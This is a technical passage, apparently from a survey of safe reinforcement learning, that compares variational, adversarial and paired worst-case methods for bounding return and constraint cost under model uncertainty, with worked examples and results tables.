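Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, had already trained a model and a policy on one objective. Their method, VMBPO, uses the reward itself instead of its logarithm. For a fixed policy, and after division by a temperature η, the objective is

E_q[R(τ)] − KL(q‖p*)/η.

Unlike MnM's, this objective works for rewards of any sign. But when q is p*, the divergence is zero and the objective equals the true return, so its maximum over q is at least the true return. That maximum is (1/η) log E[exp(ηR)], which for small η is roughly J_r + (η/2) Var(R). In the example with η = 1, the maximising model gives A a probability of 0.95 and the objective is 3.36, above the true return of 2.5.

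The variance term makes VMBPO risk-seeking. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a three-state problem where one state gives slightly more reward than another, but wind knocks the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and collected less reward than MnM, which chose the calm one.

For cost, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. The exponential objective's maximum over q is never below J_c, but training approaches that maximum from below, so the objective can underestimate the cost until the search over q is finished. Suppose the cost is 4 after A and 1 after B, for a true cost of 2.5. If the model gives A a probability of 0.2, the objective is 1.41, and we can't tell from that value alone that the search is unfinished. MnM's inequality holds at every stage of training, provided the ratio is correct.

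*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) extends the exponential approach to a negative risk parameter, which makes the learned model pessimistic. In a grid with a cliff, the risk-averse policy took longer routes that avoided the edge, while the risk-seeking policy took the shortest path and sometimes fell. The negative parameter makes the method similar to adversarial models, and its objective is certain to be a lower bound on return only once the search for the pessimistic model has finished. Falling off the cliff counts as a large negative reward, so there is no separate cost signal or budget.

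The exponential is also hard to learn numerically. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) tried four risk settings on a simple pole-balancing task. Learning exponentiated values directly gave an optimal policy in only one setting, while working with logarithms and limiting the size of the updates did so in all four.

### A ceiling on cost from the same theorem

The theorem applies to any positive signal, so a developer could put cost in place of reward. The result is a floor on cost, which is the wrong direction for a safety guarantee. (It is not useless, since a floor above the budget proves that the policy is unsafe.)

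The safety return turns the direction around. Put log(c_max − c) in place of log r in the per-step bound, keep everything else, and call the result L_s. Because the safety return is c_max/(1 − γ) − J_c,

J_c ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) − exp(L_s).

This bound holds for any q, as does the lower bound on return. It is derived from the theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues but is not itself a published result. Unlike in the usual definition, c_max must be strictly larger than any cost the policy can incur in one step, because a step that costs exactly c_max has a safety reward of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In the site–depot chain, where the cost at the site is 1, c_max = 2 is large enough. With an exact model, the bound on cost for the robot that always leaves is then 1.70, compared with a true cost of 1.6 and a budget of 1.9.

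One learned model can therefore support both bounds if each has its own corrected signal. Both bounds use the same rollouts and the same ratio p*/q, so a single classifier is enough. However, a classifier that overstates this ratio raises the lower bound on return and lowers the upper bound on cost, which is dangerous because it makes both bounds too optimistic.

Without the correction, cost estimates from an optimistic model can be badly wrong. The expected cost of raw rollouts under q_r is J_c + Cov(R, C)/J_r, where C(τ) is the discounted cost of a trajectory and the covariance is over real trajectories. The model therefore overestimates cost when high returns go with high costs, and underestimates it when they go with low costs. If the costs in the example are swapped, so that A costs 1 and B costs 4, the raw rollouts of (0.8, 0.2) give a cost of 1.6, while the true cost is still 2.5.

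That second case includes the ordinary crash, which is less likely under the optimistic model than in reality. In the site–depot chain with the hazard moved to the depot, the return-optimal model gives a cost of 0.37 for the robot that always leaves, while the true cost is 0.40.

### What sharing one model costs

In the trajectory form, the slack in each bound is the divergence from q to the best model for that bound, which is q_r for return and q_s for cost. q_s multiplies each trajectory's real probability by its safety return S(τ) and normalizes the result. A single q can make both bounds exact only if q_r and q_s are the same, which requires R(τ) and S(τ) to be proportional across all trajectories, not just to rank them in the same order.

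When A costs 4 and B costs 1, the two best models differ as much as the example allows. With c_max = 5, the safety return is 1 after A and 4 after B, so q_s is (0.2, 0.8). The true return and the true cost are both 2.5 in every row below.

| Probability of A in the model | Raw return | Floor on return | Raw cost | Ceiling on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (best for return) | 3.4 | 2.50 | 3.4 | 3.91 |
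| 0.5 (accurate) | 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 (best for safety return) | 1.6 | 1.09 | 1.6 | 2.50 |

All three models give valid bounds, but with a budget of 2.8, only the last one's bounds show that the policy is safe, and its lower bound on return is less than half the true return. The theorem doesn't require the two bounds to share a model, so a developer could keep the first and last models and get 2.5 for both bounds, though this requires a second model and a second classifier.

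With the costs swapped, the safety return is 4 after A and 1 after B, the same as the return. The model (0.8, 0.2) is then best for both, and it gives a lower bound of 2.5 on return and an upper bound of 2.5 on cost. Its raw rollouts understate cost by more than a third in this case, so the cost bound relies heavily on the correction.

c_max also affects how tight the bound is. Raising it to 10 in the original example makes the safety return nearly the same for every outcome. This lowers the ceiling on cost from 3.00 to 2.65 for an accurate model, but raises it from 3.91 to 4.63 for the return-optimal model, which is more than the worst outcome could cost. A model tilted towards return therefore needs c_max as low as the positivity condition comfortably allows.

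Rare hazards are harder still, because slack in the bound lowers the guaranteed safety return by a percentage, and a small percentage of a large safety return can be many times the cost. Suppose γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and the true cost is 2, so the safety return is 98. A divergence of 0.0005 per step is enough to cause a slack of 0.05 in the logarithm, which reduces the guaranteed safety return to 93.2. The ceiling on cost is then 6.8, more than three times the true cost. The same slack lowers the floor on return by only 5%, so a shared model that looks adequate for return can still make the cost bound useless in practice.

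### What the multiplier does to the bound

The usual Lagrangian reward, r − λc, has no logarithm when the weighted cost exceeds the reward, because it is then negative. Using r + λ(c_max − c) instead keeps the reward positive and ranks policies in the same order, because for a given λ the two differ by the constant λc_max at each step. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the return plus λ times the safety return.

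A lower bound on the sum does not give a lower bound on either part. In the original example with λ = 1, the sum is 5 after both outcomes, so an accurate model gives an exact bound of 5. But return and cost could both be 1 or both be 4, so even with this exact bound, a developer can't tell whether the policy is within budget.

The best model for the sum also changes with λ. It weights each trajectory by R + λS, so it is tilted towards return when λ is small and towards safety when λ is large. In the example, its probability for A falls from 0.8 at λ = 0 to 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.32 at λ = 4. The raw cost in its rollouts falls from 3.4 to 2.5 and then to 1.96, although the policy and the real world have not changed.

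As a result, λ can stop rising while the policy is still over budget. Suppose the budget is 2, the true cost is 2.5, and the update to λ uses the model's raw predicted cost. While the predicted cost exceeds 2, λ rises, which makes the model predict a lower cost. At λ = 3.5, the model gives A a probability of one third and predicts a cost of exactly 2, so λ stops rising even though the true cost is still 25% over budget. In a real system the policy would change too, but some of the apparent improvement in safety could still come from the change in the model.

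A better option is to add the two logarithmic bounds. Let L_r be the bound for return, give the safety bound a weight μ, and maximise L_r + μL_s. Each part remains a valid bound for whatever q the training finds, so a developer can read off both at any time. But μ is no longer the price of cost in units of reward. A small change in log J_r is the change in J_r divided by J_r, and likewise for the safety return, so when both bounds are tight the effective multiplier is

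λ = μ · J_r / (safety return).

With γ = 0.9 and c_max = 1, a policy with a return of 4 and a cost of 2 has a safety return of 8, so μ = 1 acts like λ = 0.5. If training raises the return to 8 and the cost to 6, the safety return is 4 and the same μ acts like λ = 2. The penalty usefully gets stricter as return and cost rise, but it does not depend on the cost budget. To enforce a budget d, training should require L_s ≥ log(c_max/(1 − γ) − d) and raise μ while L_s is below that threshold. A policy that meets this constraint has a real cost of at most d if the ratio is exact.

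The best shared model for the sum of logarithms is a compromise between q_r and q_s. It weights each trajectory by R^(1/(1+μ)) · S^(μ/(1+μ)), a weighted geometric mean of R and S. In the original example with μ = 1, both outcomes get the same weight, so the best shared model is the accurate one, which has a floor of 2 and a ceiling of 3.

### The nearest tested relatives

No published work appears to test MnM or VMBPO with a cost constraint and learned dynamics. The closest tested method is CVPO, introduced in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022). It also maximises a variational bound, but its q follows the real transitions, so the transition terms cancel in the bound and only the action probabilities vary. Each round makes actions with high expected return and low expected cost more likely, using weights found by solving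 a convex optimisation problem instead of gradually adjusting λ. On simulated robots, Liu and colleagues report better constraint satisfaction than their baselines and up to 1,000 times better sample efficiency than methods that learn only from fresh data.

Researchers who treat control as inference keep the real transitions as standard. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) imposes the same restriction, so that the optimisation can change the policy but not the dynamics. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on CVPO to train one policy for many budgets.

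Outside the family, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) did combine a learned model with a cost constraint in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*. Their method performed as well as model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and kept to the constraint about as well. They also point out that checking a constraint requires accurate estimates, but model errors accumulate over a rollout.

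CVPO requires the expected cost under q to stay within the budget. This is reasonable while q follows the real transitions, but if q can change them, the optimisation can meet the budget by making hazards rarer in the model. In the original example with a budget of 2, lowering the model's probability of A to one third meets the budget with a divergence from reality of only 0.057, but the real cost remains 2.5. A model-based version of CVPO that lets the dynamics vary would have to constrain the corrected safety bound instead of the model's own expected cost.

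## Using one adversarial model for return and cost together

The variational bounds rely on a probability ratio that the data may not determine. Adversarial methods instead train the policy against the worst member of the uncertainty set U. A simulator runs one set of dynamics at a time, so using a single adversarial model to generate both rewards and costs saves computation. The guarantees on the resulting return and cost estimates depend on which quantity the model is worst for.

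### Worst for one signal, used for both

Russel and colleagues built the first algorithm of this kind, the robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG). At each step of a simulated episode, RCPG finds the next-state distribution in the L1 ball that is worst for the chosen signal, samples the next state from it, and records both the reward and the cost. After the episode, it adjusts the policy to raise return minus λ times cost, and changes λ by the difference between the recorded cost and the budget.

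In the derivation, the update for λ uses the cost under cost's own worst-case kernel. The algorithm uses the cost recorded in the shared episode, which can be lower. In the site–depot chain with a budget of 1.9, the policy that leaves a quarter of the time passes under the kernel that is worst for return, so RCPG lowers λ although the policy can exceed the budget. With the kernel that is worst for cost, λ moves the right way, but the recorded return is too high. (Implementers should follow the derivation and not the printed pseudocode, which minimises over kernels a cost that the text maximises.)

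The paper's experiment compares distributions of return on an inventory problem. The paper doesn't report constraint costs, so readers can't tell whether the policies stayed within their budgets.

Ma and colleagues repeat an objection from Wang, Miao and Zou that RCPG ignores how the worst-case kernel changes with the policy, so its updates are not true gradients of the worst-case objective. The omission is mostly harmless for the signal that defines the kernel, because by Danskin's theorem the dependence drops out of that signal's gradient wherever the worst-case kernel is unique and computed exactly. The theorem does not cover the other signal. With an L1 ball, the kernel stays fixed until two states swap places in the ranking, and then it jumps. The old and new kernels are equally bad for return at that point, so the worst-case return is continuous, but the cost recorded alongside it can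 jump.

### Minimising the weighted sum

Bossens proposes making the kernel worst for the quantity the policy is actually trained on. In the robust-Lagrangian version of RCPG, nature picks, for each state and action, the distribution in the L1 ball with the lowest expected value of

V_r(s′) − λV_c(s′),

where V_r and V_c are the return and cost still to come from the next state. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary robust problem with the single reward r − λc. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that one unchanging kernel then attains the worst case for a fixed policy, if the set is rectangular, compact and convex.

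The algorithm can still find the minimum by sorting, but the ranking now depends on λ. Suppose the earlier action has estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the radius lets 0.1 of probability move. The return values are 10, 6 and 2, and the cost values are 1, 0 and 5, so the combined values are 10 − λ, 6 and 2 − 5λ. The third state always ranks lowest, so it gains the 0.1. When λ is below 4, the first state ranks highest and loses the 0.1, which gives expected next values of 6.4 for return and 1.9 for cost. When λ is above 4, the second state loses it instead, and the values are 6.8 and 2.0. No value of λ gives both the lowest possible return, 6.4, and the highest possible cost, 2.0.

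Sorting also has a practical drawback, since changing one estimate can alter the dynamics everywhere at once. Bossens therefore offers a second version, Adversarial RCPG, which replaces the sort with a neural network trained to output next-state distributions. The network starts at the estimated dynamics and learns by gradient descent to lower the policy's weighted sum, so the adversary is easy at first and becomes harder during training.

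A second multiplier penalises the network for leaving the L1 balls. Bossens computes the gradient of this penalty on randomly drawn states and actions. If the algorithm measured the violation only on states the adversary visits, the adversary could reduce the penalty by steering towards states where its violation happens to be small.

Gradient descent approaches the minimum from above, so until the trained adversary network converges, its weighted sum can be higher than the true worst case and therefore not a valid bound. The sorting version avoids this problem when its critics are exact.

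### What the weighted sum guarantees

For any kernel P in U, the return J_r(π, P) is at least the minimum return over U, and the cost J_c(π, P) is at most the maximum cost over U. Since λ is not negative,

J_r(π, P) − λJ_c(π, P) ≥ min J_r − λ max J_c.

This holds for every P in U, including the one that minimises the left-hand side, so

min over P of [J_r − λJ_c] ≥ (min J_r) − λ(max J_c).

For λ above zero, the two sides are equal exactly when a single kernel gives both the lowest return and the highest cost.

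If U contains the true dynamics, the left-hand side is a valid lower bound on the true weighted sum, and it is at least as tight as the bound from two separate worst cases. But its return and cost components may not be safe bounds on their own, because the return can be higher than the worst-case return, and the cost lower than the worst-case cost, but never the reverse.

This difficulty also affects planning methods. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues rule out standard robust value iteration on the combined value because the worst-case models for reward and constraint may differ. The iteration correctly solves the weighted problem, but that problem is not the robust constrained one.

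A developer can still extract a bound on cost from the sum. Let L be the minimum of J_r − λJ_c over U, and R_max the largest return possible. The true cost then satisfies

J_c ≤ (R_max − L)/λ.

For the quarter-leaving policy, R_max is 2. The formula gives a cost ceiling of 1.970 at λ = 2 and 1.945 at λ = 10. Both ceilings are valid, since the exact worst case is 1.939, and both exceed the budget of 1.9. The ceiling approaches the exact worst case as λ grows because the adversary's objective puts less weight on return.

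### The adversary switches with λ

In the chain, return and cost are the same number V, so the weighted sum is (1 − λ)V. When λ is below 1, the adversary minimises V by choosing u = 0.25. When λ is above 1, the factor 1 − λ is negative, so the adversary maximises V by choosing u = 0.75. At λ = 1 the sum is zero for every u, so all kernels are equally bad.

| λ for the quarter-leaving policy | Kernel chosen | Reported return | Reported cost | Next move of λ, with d = 1.9 |
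|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | u = 0.25 | 1.829 (valid floor) | 1.829 (too low) | Down |
| Above 1 | u = 0.75 | 1.939 (too high) | 1.939 (valid ceiling) | Up |

Whether this policy appears to meet the cost budget therefore depends on the initial value of λ. With the same policy, budget and data, and a step size of 0.1, λ falls by about 0.007 per update if it starts at 0.9 and reaches zero after 126 updates. If it starts at 1.1, it rises by about 0.004 per update indefinitely.

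This behaviour also occurs outside the chain. Suppose kernel A minimises the weighted sum at some λ, and kernel B minimises it at a larger one. A's sum is no higher than B's at the smaller λ, and B's is no higher than A's at the larger. Adding the two inequalities shows that B's cost is at least as high as A's, and the first inequality then shows that B's return is too. So for a fixed policy, raising λ makes the reported cost more pessimistic and the reported return more optimistic. If the reported cost crosses the budget as λ changes, the update pushes λ away from the crossing on both sides. In the variational method, by contrast, a larger λ made the model predict a lower cost, so λ could settle too early.

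Learning the policy at the same time adds a cycle. While λ is below 1, the policy gains by leaving the site less often, and the cost computed under the adversary's model stays within budget as long as the policy leaves at least 14.0% of the time. Below that frequency, λ starts to rise. Once λ passes 1, the adversary switches to u = 0.75, the policy gains by leaving more often, and λ keeps rising until the frequency reaches 42.1%. Every policy between those two frequencies passes the budget check when λ is below 1 but fails it when λ is above 1, so a developer who stops training when the computed cost is within budget may end up with any of them.

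Moving the hazard to the depot removes the problem. Cost is then 2 − V, so the weighted sum is (1 + λ)V − 2λ, and its minimum is at u = 0.25 for every λ. A developer can use the earlier test for a shared kernel to find out in advance which of these situations applies, at least for the policy tested.

### When nature also sets the multiplier

One version of the single-adversary problem is exactly right. Fix the policy first, and then let nature choose the kernel and the multiplier together, with no upper limit on λ:

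min over P in U and λ ≥ 0 of J_r(π, P) − λ(J_c(π, P) − d).

If some kernel in U puts the policy's cost over budget, nature can choose that kernel and raise λ without limit, which drives the score to minus infinity. If no kernel does, the term with λ cannot lower the score, so nature sets λ = 0 and picks the kernel with the lowest return. The score is then the worst-case return for a policy that is safe, meaning within budget under every kernel, and minus infinity for any other policy. Maximising the score over policies solves the robust constrained MDP whenever a safe policy exists.

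The formula contains one kernel, but nature effectively considers two, one for cost and one for return. It first looks for a kernel that breaks the budget, and it minimizes return only if it finds none. For the policy that leaves a quarter of the time, it finds a violation at u = 0.75, so the policy is rejected. For the policy that leaves 42.1% of the time, it finds no violation, and the minimum return is 1.727, which is the correct guarantee.

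Practical algorithms depart from this version in three ways, and each departure gives something up.

A cap is the mildest. If λ cannot exceed Λ, the score becomes

min over P in U of J_r(π, P) − Λ · max(0, J_c(π, P) − d),

so going over budget has a finite price. For the quarter-leaving policy, nature prefers the unsafe kernel only if Λ is above 2.81. Below that, u = 0.25 with λ = 0 gives the lower score, and the violation doesn't show. Even with larger caps, the best policy for the capped problem spends slightly too much: its worst-case cost is 1.926 for Λ = 5 and 1.903 for Λ = 50.

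If returns are never negative and some policy meets the budget, the excess is at most R_max/Λ. In the chain with Λ = 50, this bound is 0.04. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, R_max is 100, so the bound at the same Λ is 2. A developer can compensate by lowering the training budget by R_max/Λ, provided some policy can meet the lower budget. This assumes that the joint minimisation over kernel and multiplier is exact.

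Slow updates are more damaging. They hold λ nearly still while the adversary searches, so the adversary never combines an unsafe kernel with a large multiplier. In the chain, the search then gets stuck at u = 0.25 and λ = 0, because it would have to change both together to find the violation. With λ at zero, u = 0.25 is the worst kernel, and with u = 0.25 the cost is within budget, so λ stays at zero.

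Swapping the order of optimisation means choosing λ before the policy, as the objectives in the RCPG papers do. The policy then only has to do well at that one value of λ. In the chain, the λ that minimises the best achievable score is 1, where reward and penalty cancel at every step and every policy scores λd = 1.9. No policy within budget can guarantee more than 1.727, so the swapped problem's value is too high by 0.173, a difference called a duality gap.

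### Inventory and navigation tests

Bossens compared the two new versions with both forms of the original RCPG, one that uses the worst case for return and one that uses the worst case for cost, and with a constrained method that assumes no model error. A random policy first collected data, which the robust methods used to build L1 sets at 90% confidence. Each method then trained for 5,000 episodes. Bossens repeated training 20 times and tested each resulting policy 50 times on each of a set of perturbed dynamics.

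The non-robust method trained on the central simulator rather than on a model estimated from data. This gives it more accurate dynamics than it would have in practice, so the comparison somewhat favors it over the robust methods.

The score is the penalised return (higher is better), which subtracts 500 for each unit of cost above the budget. It is the capped score above with Λ = 500, but averaged over the test dynamics, whereas the capped problem would take the worst value.

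| Test | Adversarial RCPG | Robust Lagrangian | Worst case for return | Worst case for cost | No robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,058.6 | 31.8 | −3,843.1 | −7,812.0 | −3,977.0 |
| Safe Navigation 1A | −76.7 | −190.5 | −4,825.8 | −200.0 | −133.6 |
| Safe Navigation 1B | −71.9 | −273.9 | −4,751.3 | −735.3 | −123.5 |
| Safe Navigation 2A | −48.1 | −316.8 | −275.7 | −30.6 | −259.1 |
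| Safe Navigation 2B | −1,437.2 | −1,451.0 | −1,825.0 | −1,259.3 | −1,681.6 |

In the inventory task, the agent buys stock for resale and incurs a constraint cost for buying more than a limit. The tests change the mean and spread of demand. The robust Lagrangian does far better than the rest, and the version built around cost does worst of the five. Training with a kernel that is pessimistic about cost therefore doesn't guarantee a low cost in tests. The trained adversary's smoother learning brings no benefit here. Bossens suggests that the abrupt changes matter less in this task because any stock level can follow any other.

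The first navigation task is a 5-by-5 grid with six hazardous cells and a budget of 3. Test 1A changes the probability that a move succeeds, and test 1B shifts the outcomes of randomly chosen moves. The cost version scored exactly −200 in 1A because its policy kept within budget but never reached the goal in the 200 steps allowed per episode. The robust Lagrangian also stayed safe without finding a path to the goal. Adversarial RCPG found one, which Bossens attributes to its gradual training. The non-robust method beat the robust Lagrangian on both tests, so optimising the correct weighted sum mattered less here than whether the method could learn.

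In the second navigation task, the budget is only 0.4 and four of the cells cost 1 each. The version that takes its worst case over cost alone scores best in both tests. Bossens argues that this is because staying within budget is harder in this grid than eventually reaching the goal. Its lead over Adversarial RCPG in test 2A is small, −30.6 against −48.1, with reported uncertainties of 8.1 and 9.7. The robust Lagrangian averages −316.8 with an uncertainty of 282.0, so a few bad runs may explain its poor average.

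Bossens capped λ at 500 and started it at 50 for inventory but at 1 for navigation, because inventory policies can meet the constraint from the outset, while navigation policies must first find a route. In a single-adversary method, the starting value also influences which kernel the policy trains against. The experiments don't vary the starting value separately, so we can't tell how much of the difference between tasks comes from it.

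### Mirror descent for policy and adversary

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) starts from the correct order, in which nature chooses the kernel and the multiplier after the policy is set. The algorithm alternates between three updates.

The policy update is mirror descent, a gradient step that limits how far the new policy moves from the old one. In the tabular version, it multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q/α) and rescales, where Q is the action's expected future reward after penalties and a larger α makes the step smaller. With α = 2 and two equally likely actions whose Q values differ by 1, the update changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.62 and 0.38.

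The kernel update takes similar limited steps, but lowers the same weighted sum while staying inside U. This update replaces both the sort and the soft penalty of the earlier methods.

The update to the multiplier λ uses a step size η and the cost under the current kernel minus the budget, written e. The new λ is the larger of λ + ηe and −ηe, and the next policy and kernel updates use the new λ plus ηe as the penalty. Suppose λ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and the policy is 3 under budget, so e = −3. The two candidates are 0.2 and 0.3, so λ becomes 0.3 and the penalty is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. This augmented form responds to both the latest cost and the accumulated history, and it gives smoother behaviour than clipping λ at zero. However, it does not remove the switch in the chain. For the quarter-leaving policy under u = 0.25, repeated updates still take the penalty to zero if it starts below 1.

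The analysis makes four assumptions. Costs and rewards are bounded, the starting distribution gives every state some probability, the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, and for every kernel in U, some policy strictly satisfies the constraints (Slater's condition). Slater's condition makes the order of optimisation irrelevant in an ordinary constrained problem, but not in the robust one. In the chain, the condition holds because always leaving keeps the cost at or below 1.778 for every u, well under 1.9, but the two orders still give 1.9 and 1.727.

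The main theorem for learning from samples adds the condition that the uncertainty set's L1 radius be of order (1 − γ)⁴/(2γ²m ln A), where m is the number of constraints and A the number of actions. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 shrinks that radius by a factor of about 12,000, while the radius of a set built from data shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of observations. The theorem also assumes exact gradients for the adversary, so only the policy and multiplier updates use noisy estimates.

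Under these conditions, the average error falls as the cube root of the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, so reducing the error tenfold takes roughly a thousand times as many samples. The August 2025 text also derives faster rates for exact gradients. The abstract of the later conference version by Bossens and Nitanda states the cube-root rate.

The theorem bounds the average, over all iterations, of each policy's constraint cost under the adversary's kernel at that iteration. This guarantee is weaker than "robust" suggests because it does not bound the highest cost over U or the cost of the final policy. For example, two policies with costs of 1.7 and 2.1 average 1.9, so the final policy's cost can exceed a bound that the average meets.

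An implementation detail suggests that the adversary also changes abruptly in practice. Bossens and Nitanda report that the multiplier, and with it the adversary's objective, often changes sharply as constraints become active or inactive. If such a change moves the kernel parameters far enough, the policy's step size may already be too small for the policy to adapt, so they restart the step-size schedule whenever a parameter moves by more than half its largest allowed distance from the estimate. In the chain, the jump from u = 0.25 to u = 0.75 is four times that threshold.

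The experiments used three tasks: a cart balancing a pole while keeping its speed low, an inventory problem with one product, and a version with three products and three constraints. Policies from ten training seeds were tested in environments that shifted every uncertain parameter up or down by increasing amounts, in all combinations. The table gives the average penalised return after the longer training period, followed by the lowest value in any test environment. The penalty weight is 50 for the cart and 500 for the inventory tasks.

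| Task | No adversary, clipped λ | No adversary, augmented λ | Adversary, clipped λ | Adversary, augmented λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 36.1; −17.8 | 35.0; −28.3 | 37.3; 12.3 | 36.5; 13.1 |
| Inventory, one product | −838.1; −939.1 | −838.0; −938.8 | −932.5; −1,117.7 | −838.0; −939.7 |
| Inventory, three products | −1,138.5; −5,469.1 | −1,146.3; −4,663.6 | −2,198.4; −5,525.9 | −928.3; −3,117.7 |

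On the cart, the adversary barely changes the average but raises the lowest result by at least 30 points. With one product, it does not improve the results. The best policies there have a return of about 67, so a score of −838 means they exceed the budget by about 1.8 on average, with or without an adversary.

With three products, the adversary helps only with the augmented multiplier, and it makes the average considerably worse when used with clipping. Bossens and Nitanda report that the augmented version met all three constraints except at the highest levels of distortion. They also caution that even these tests may miss the worst environment in the set, so a low measured cost is not an upper bound over U.

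## Giving return and cost a worst-case model each

When different kernels are worst for return and for cost, the direct remedy is to search U twice for the same policy, once for the lowest return and once for the highest cost. The developer reports those two numbers and ignores the cost from the first search and the return from the second.

### The paired robust Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For a rectangular set, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, set out the worst-case equations for return and cost as a pair. In the notation used here, they are

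V_r(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′)V_r(s′)]

V_c(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [c(s, a) + γ · max over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′)V_c(s′)].

V_r(s) is the lowest return that any kernel in U can give from state s, and V_c(s) is the highest cost. Each equation has its own critic and its own worst-case kernel p, and neither contains λ.

Take the robot that leaves the site a quarter of the time, and start both critics from the values under the middle estimate, u = 0.5. These are 1.882 at the site and 0.941 at the depot, for return and cost alike. The update for return needs the lowest expected value after "leave", which occurs at u = 0.25:

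0.25 × 1.882 + 0.75 × 0.941 = 1.176.

The update for cost needs the highest, which occurs at u = 0.75:

0.75 × 1.882 + 0.25 × 0.941 = 1.647.

The robot stays three quarters of the time, so the new values at the site are

V_r = 1 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 1.882 + 0.25 × 1.176) = 1.853

V_c = 1 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 1.882 + 0.25 × 1.647) = 1.912.

One update moved the cost estimate from below the budget of 1.9 to above it. Because γ is 0.5, each further update at least halves the largest remaining error, and the values converge to 1.829 and 1.939.

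The starting values matter if training may stop early. If the cost critic starts at zero everywhere, after two updates it gives 1.469 at the site, far below the true worst case. If it starts at the maximum of 2 everywhere, two updates give 1.969, and with exact updates every later value is also an upper bound on the true worst case. For the same reason, the return critic should start at the lowest possible return. Neural critics don't guarantee these bounds during training, because fitting one state changes the values of others.

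λ doesn't appear in either equation, so it can no longer switch the adversary. This policy's worst-case cost is over budget for every value of λ, so every update raises λ.

### What a second worst case needs

The second bound needs a second critic and a second inner optimisation. If a neural network performs the inner optimisation, the second bound probably needs another network or at least another output. Computation grows with the number of constraints. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) runs the same critic routine separately for the objective and for each constraint, and the number of iterations grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε.

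Both bounds can use the same recorded data, fitted model and uncertainty set. For example, Wang and colleagues use a simple uncertainty set called δ-contamination, in which the next state follows the fitted model with probability 1 − δ and can be any state with probability δ. Both critics average over the same fitted model. The only difference is that the return critic assigns the remaining probability δ to the state with the lowest return, while the cost critic assigns it to the state with the highest cost. The uncertainty about "leave" in the chain has this form, with u = 0.5 as the fitted model and δ = 0.5.

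Cost can therefore have its own worst-case model without a second dynamics network. Queeney and colleagues avoid even a second set of rollouts. The agent collects ordinary transitions in one environment, and the algorithm then shifts each recorded next state once for the return critic and once for the cost critic. The agent never visits the shifted states. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, choosing the optimal shifts is equivalent to choosing the worst transition kernel in a set that limits how far probability may move.

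In the experiments, that distance is the squared relative change in each coordinate's movement, averaged over coordinates. With speed as the only coordinate and a radius of 0.01, a recorded gain of 1 metre per second can become anything from 0.9 to 1.1. For the vehicle with the uncertain motor, the return critic would learn from 0.9 and the cost critic from 1.1. One recorded transition then supplies both worst cases, though the bounds are valid only if the search finds the worst shifts.

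### R3C: two critics over three simulators

The oldest deep-learning version is R3C ("robust return, robust constraint"), from *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020). Its uncertainty set consists of three simulators that differ in one physical quantity. For a cart that swings up a pole, for example, the pole's mass is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5.

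The agent acts only in the unperturbed simulator. At each step, the algorithm records where the same state and action would have led in the perturbed simulators. The return critic's target uses the next state with the lowest return, and the cost critic's target uses the one with the highest cost. The algorithm trains the policy on V_r − λV_c and adjusts λ based on the worst-case cost.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested six tasks: three with the cart and pole, two with a two-legged walker and one with a four-legged robot. They built each variant on one or both of the standard algorithms D4PG and DMPO, and averaged the results over five seeds. The maximum return is 1,000. Overshoot is how far the average cost per step exceeds its threshold, and is zero for a policy within the threshold. The table gives averages over physical settings the agents had not trained on.

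| Model for the return critic | Model for the cost critic | D4PG: return; overshoot | DMPO: return; overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | Unperturbed | 673; 0.18 | 599; 0.19 |
| Worst of three | Unperturbed | 708; 0.17 | 686; 0.19 |
| Unperturbed | Worst of three | 684; 0.11 | 674; 0.12 |
| Average of three | Worst of three | 723; 0.12 | not run |
| Worst of three | Worst of three | 734; 0.10 | 752; 0.10 |

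This is close to an ablation of the two worst cases. Pessimism about return alone leaves the overshoot almost unchanged, while pessimism about cost cuts it by more than a third. Adding pessimism about return to pessimism about cost raises the return by 50 points with D4PG and 78 with DMPO, but the returns have reported spreads of 57 to 93 points, so the overshoot results are more convincing. Using the average model for return does nearly as well overall, but Mankowitz and colleagues found that it does worse under large perturbations.

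The table doesn't include a version that evaluates both return and cost in the simulator that is worst for return. The second row evaluates cost in the unperturbed simulator, so it doesn't test the shared-kernel shortcut.

An overshoot of 0.10 is also large relative to the thresholds, which are 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks and 0.7 in the other. The best variant is still well over its limit on average, partly because many test settings lie outside the uncertainty set. The walker, for example, trains with torso lengths from 0.30 to 0.34 but is tested on lengths from 0.42 to 0.57. A worst case over the training range doesn't cover those lengths, so the results there measure how well caution generalises rather than whether a bound holds.

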